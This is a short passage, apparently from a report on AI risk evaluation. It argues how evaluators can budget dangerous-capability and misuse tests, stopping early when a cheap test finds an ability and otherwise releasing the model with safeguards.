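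The evaluator can save money by stopping once a result justifies action. If a cheap test shows that a model can carry out a dangerous attack, a larger test is unlikely to change the decision to add safeguards. Expensive tests are most valuable when the cheap ones have found nothing and the developer wants to rely on that result. For misuse, a sensible minimum is to spend what the named attacker could afford and try several different set-ups. A developer that can't pay for this can still release the model with the safeguards it would need if the test had found the ability.
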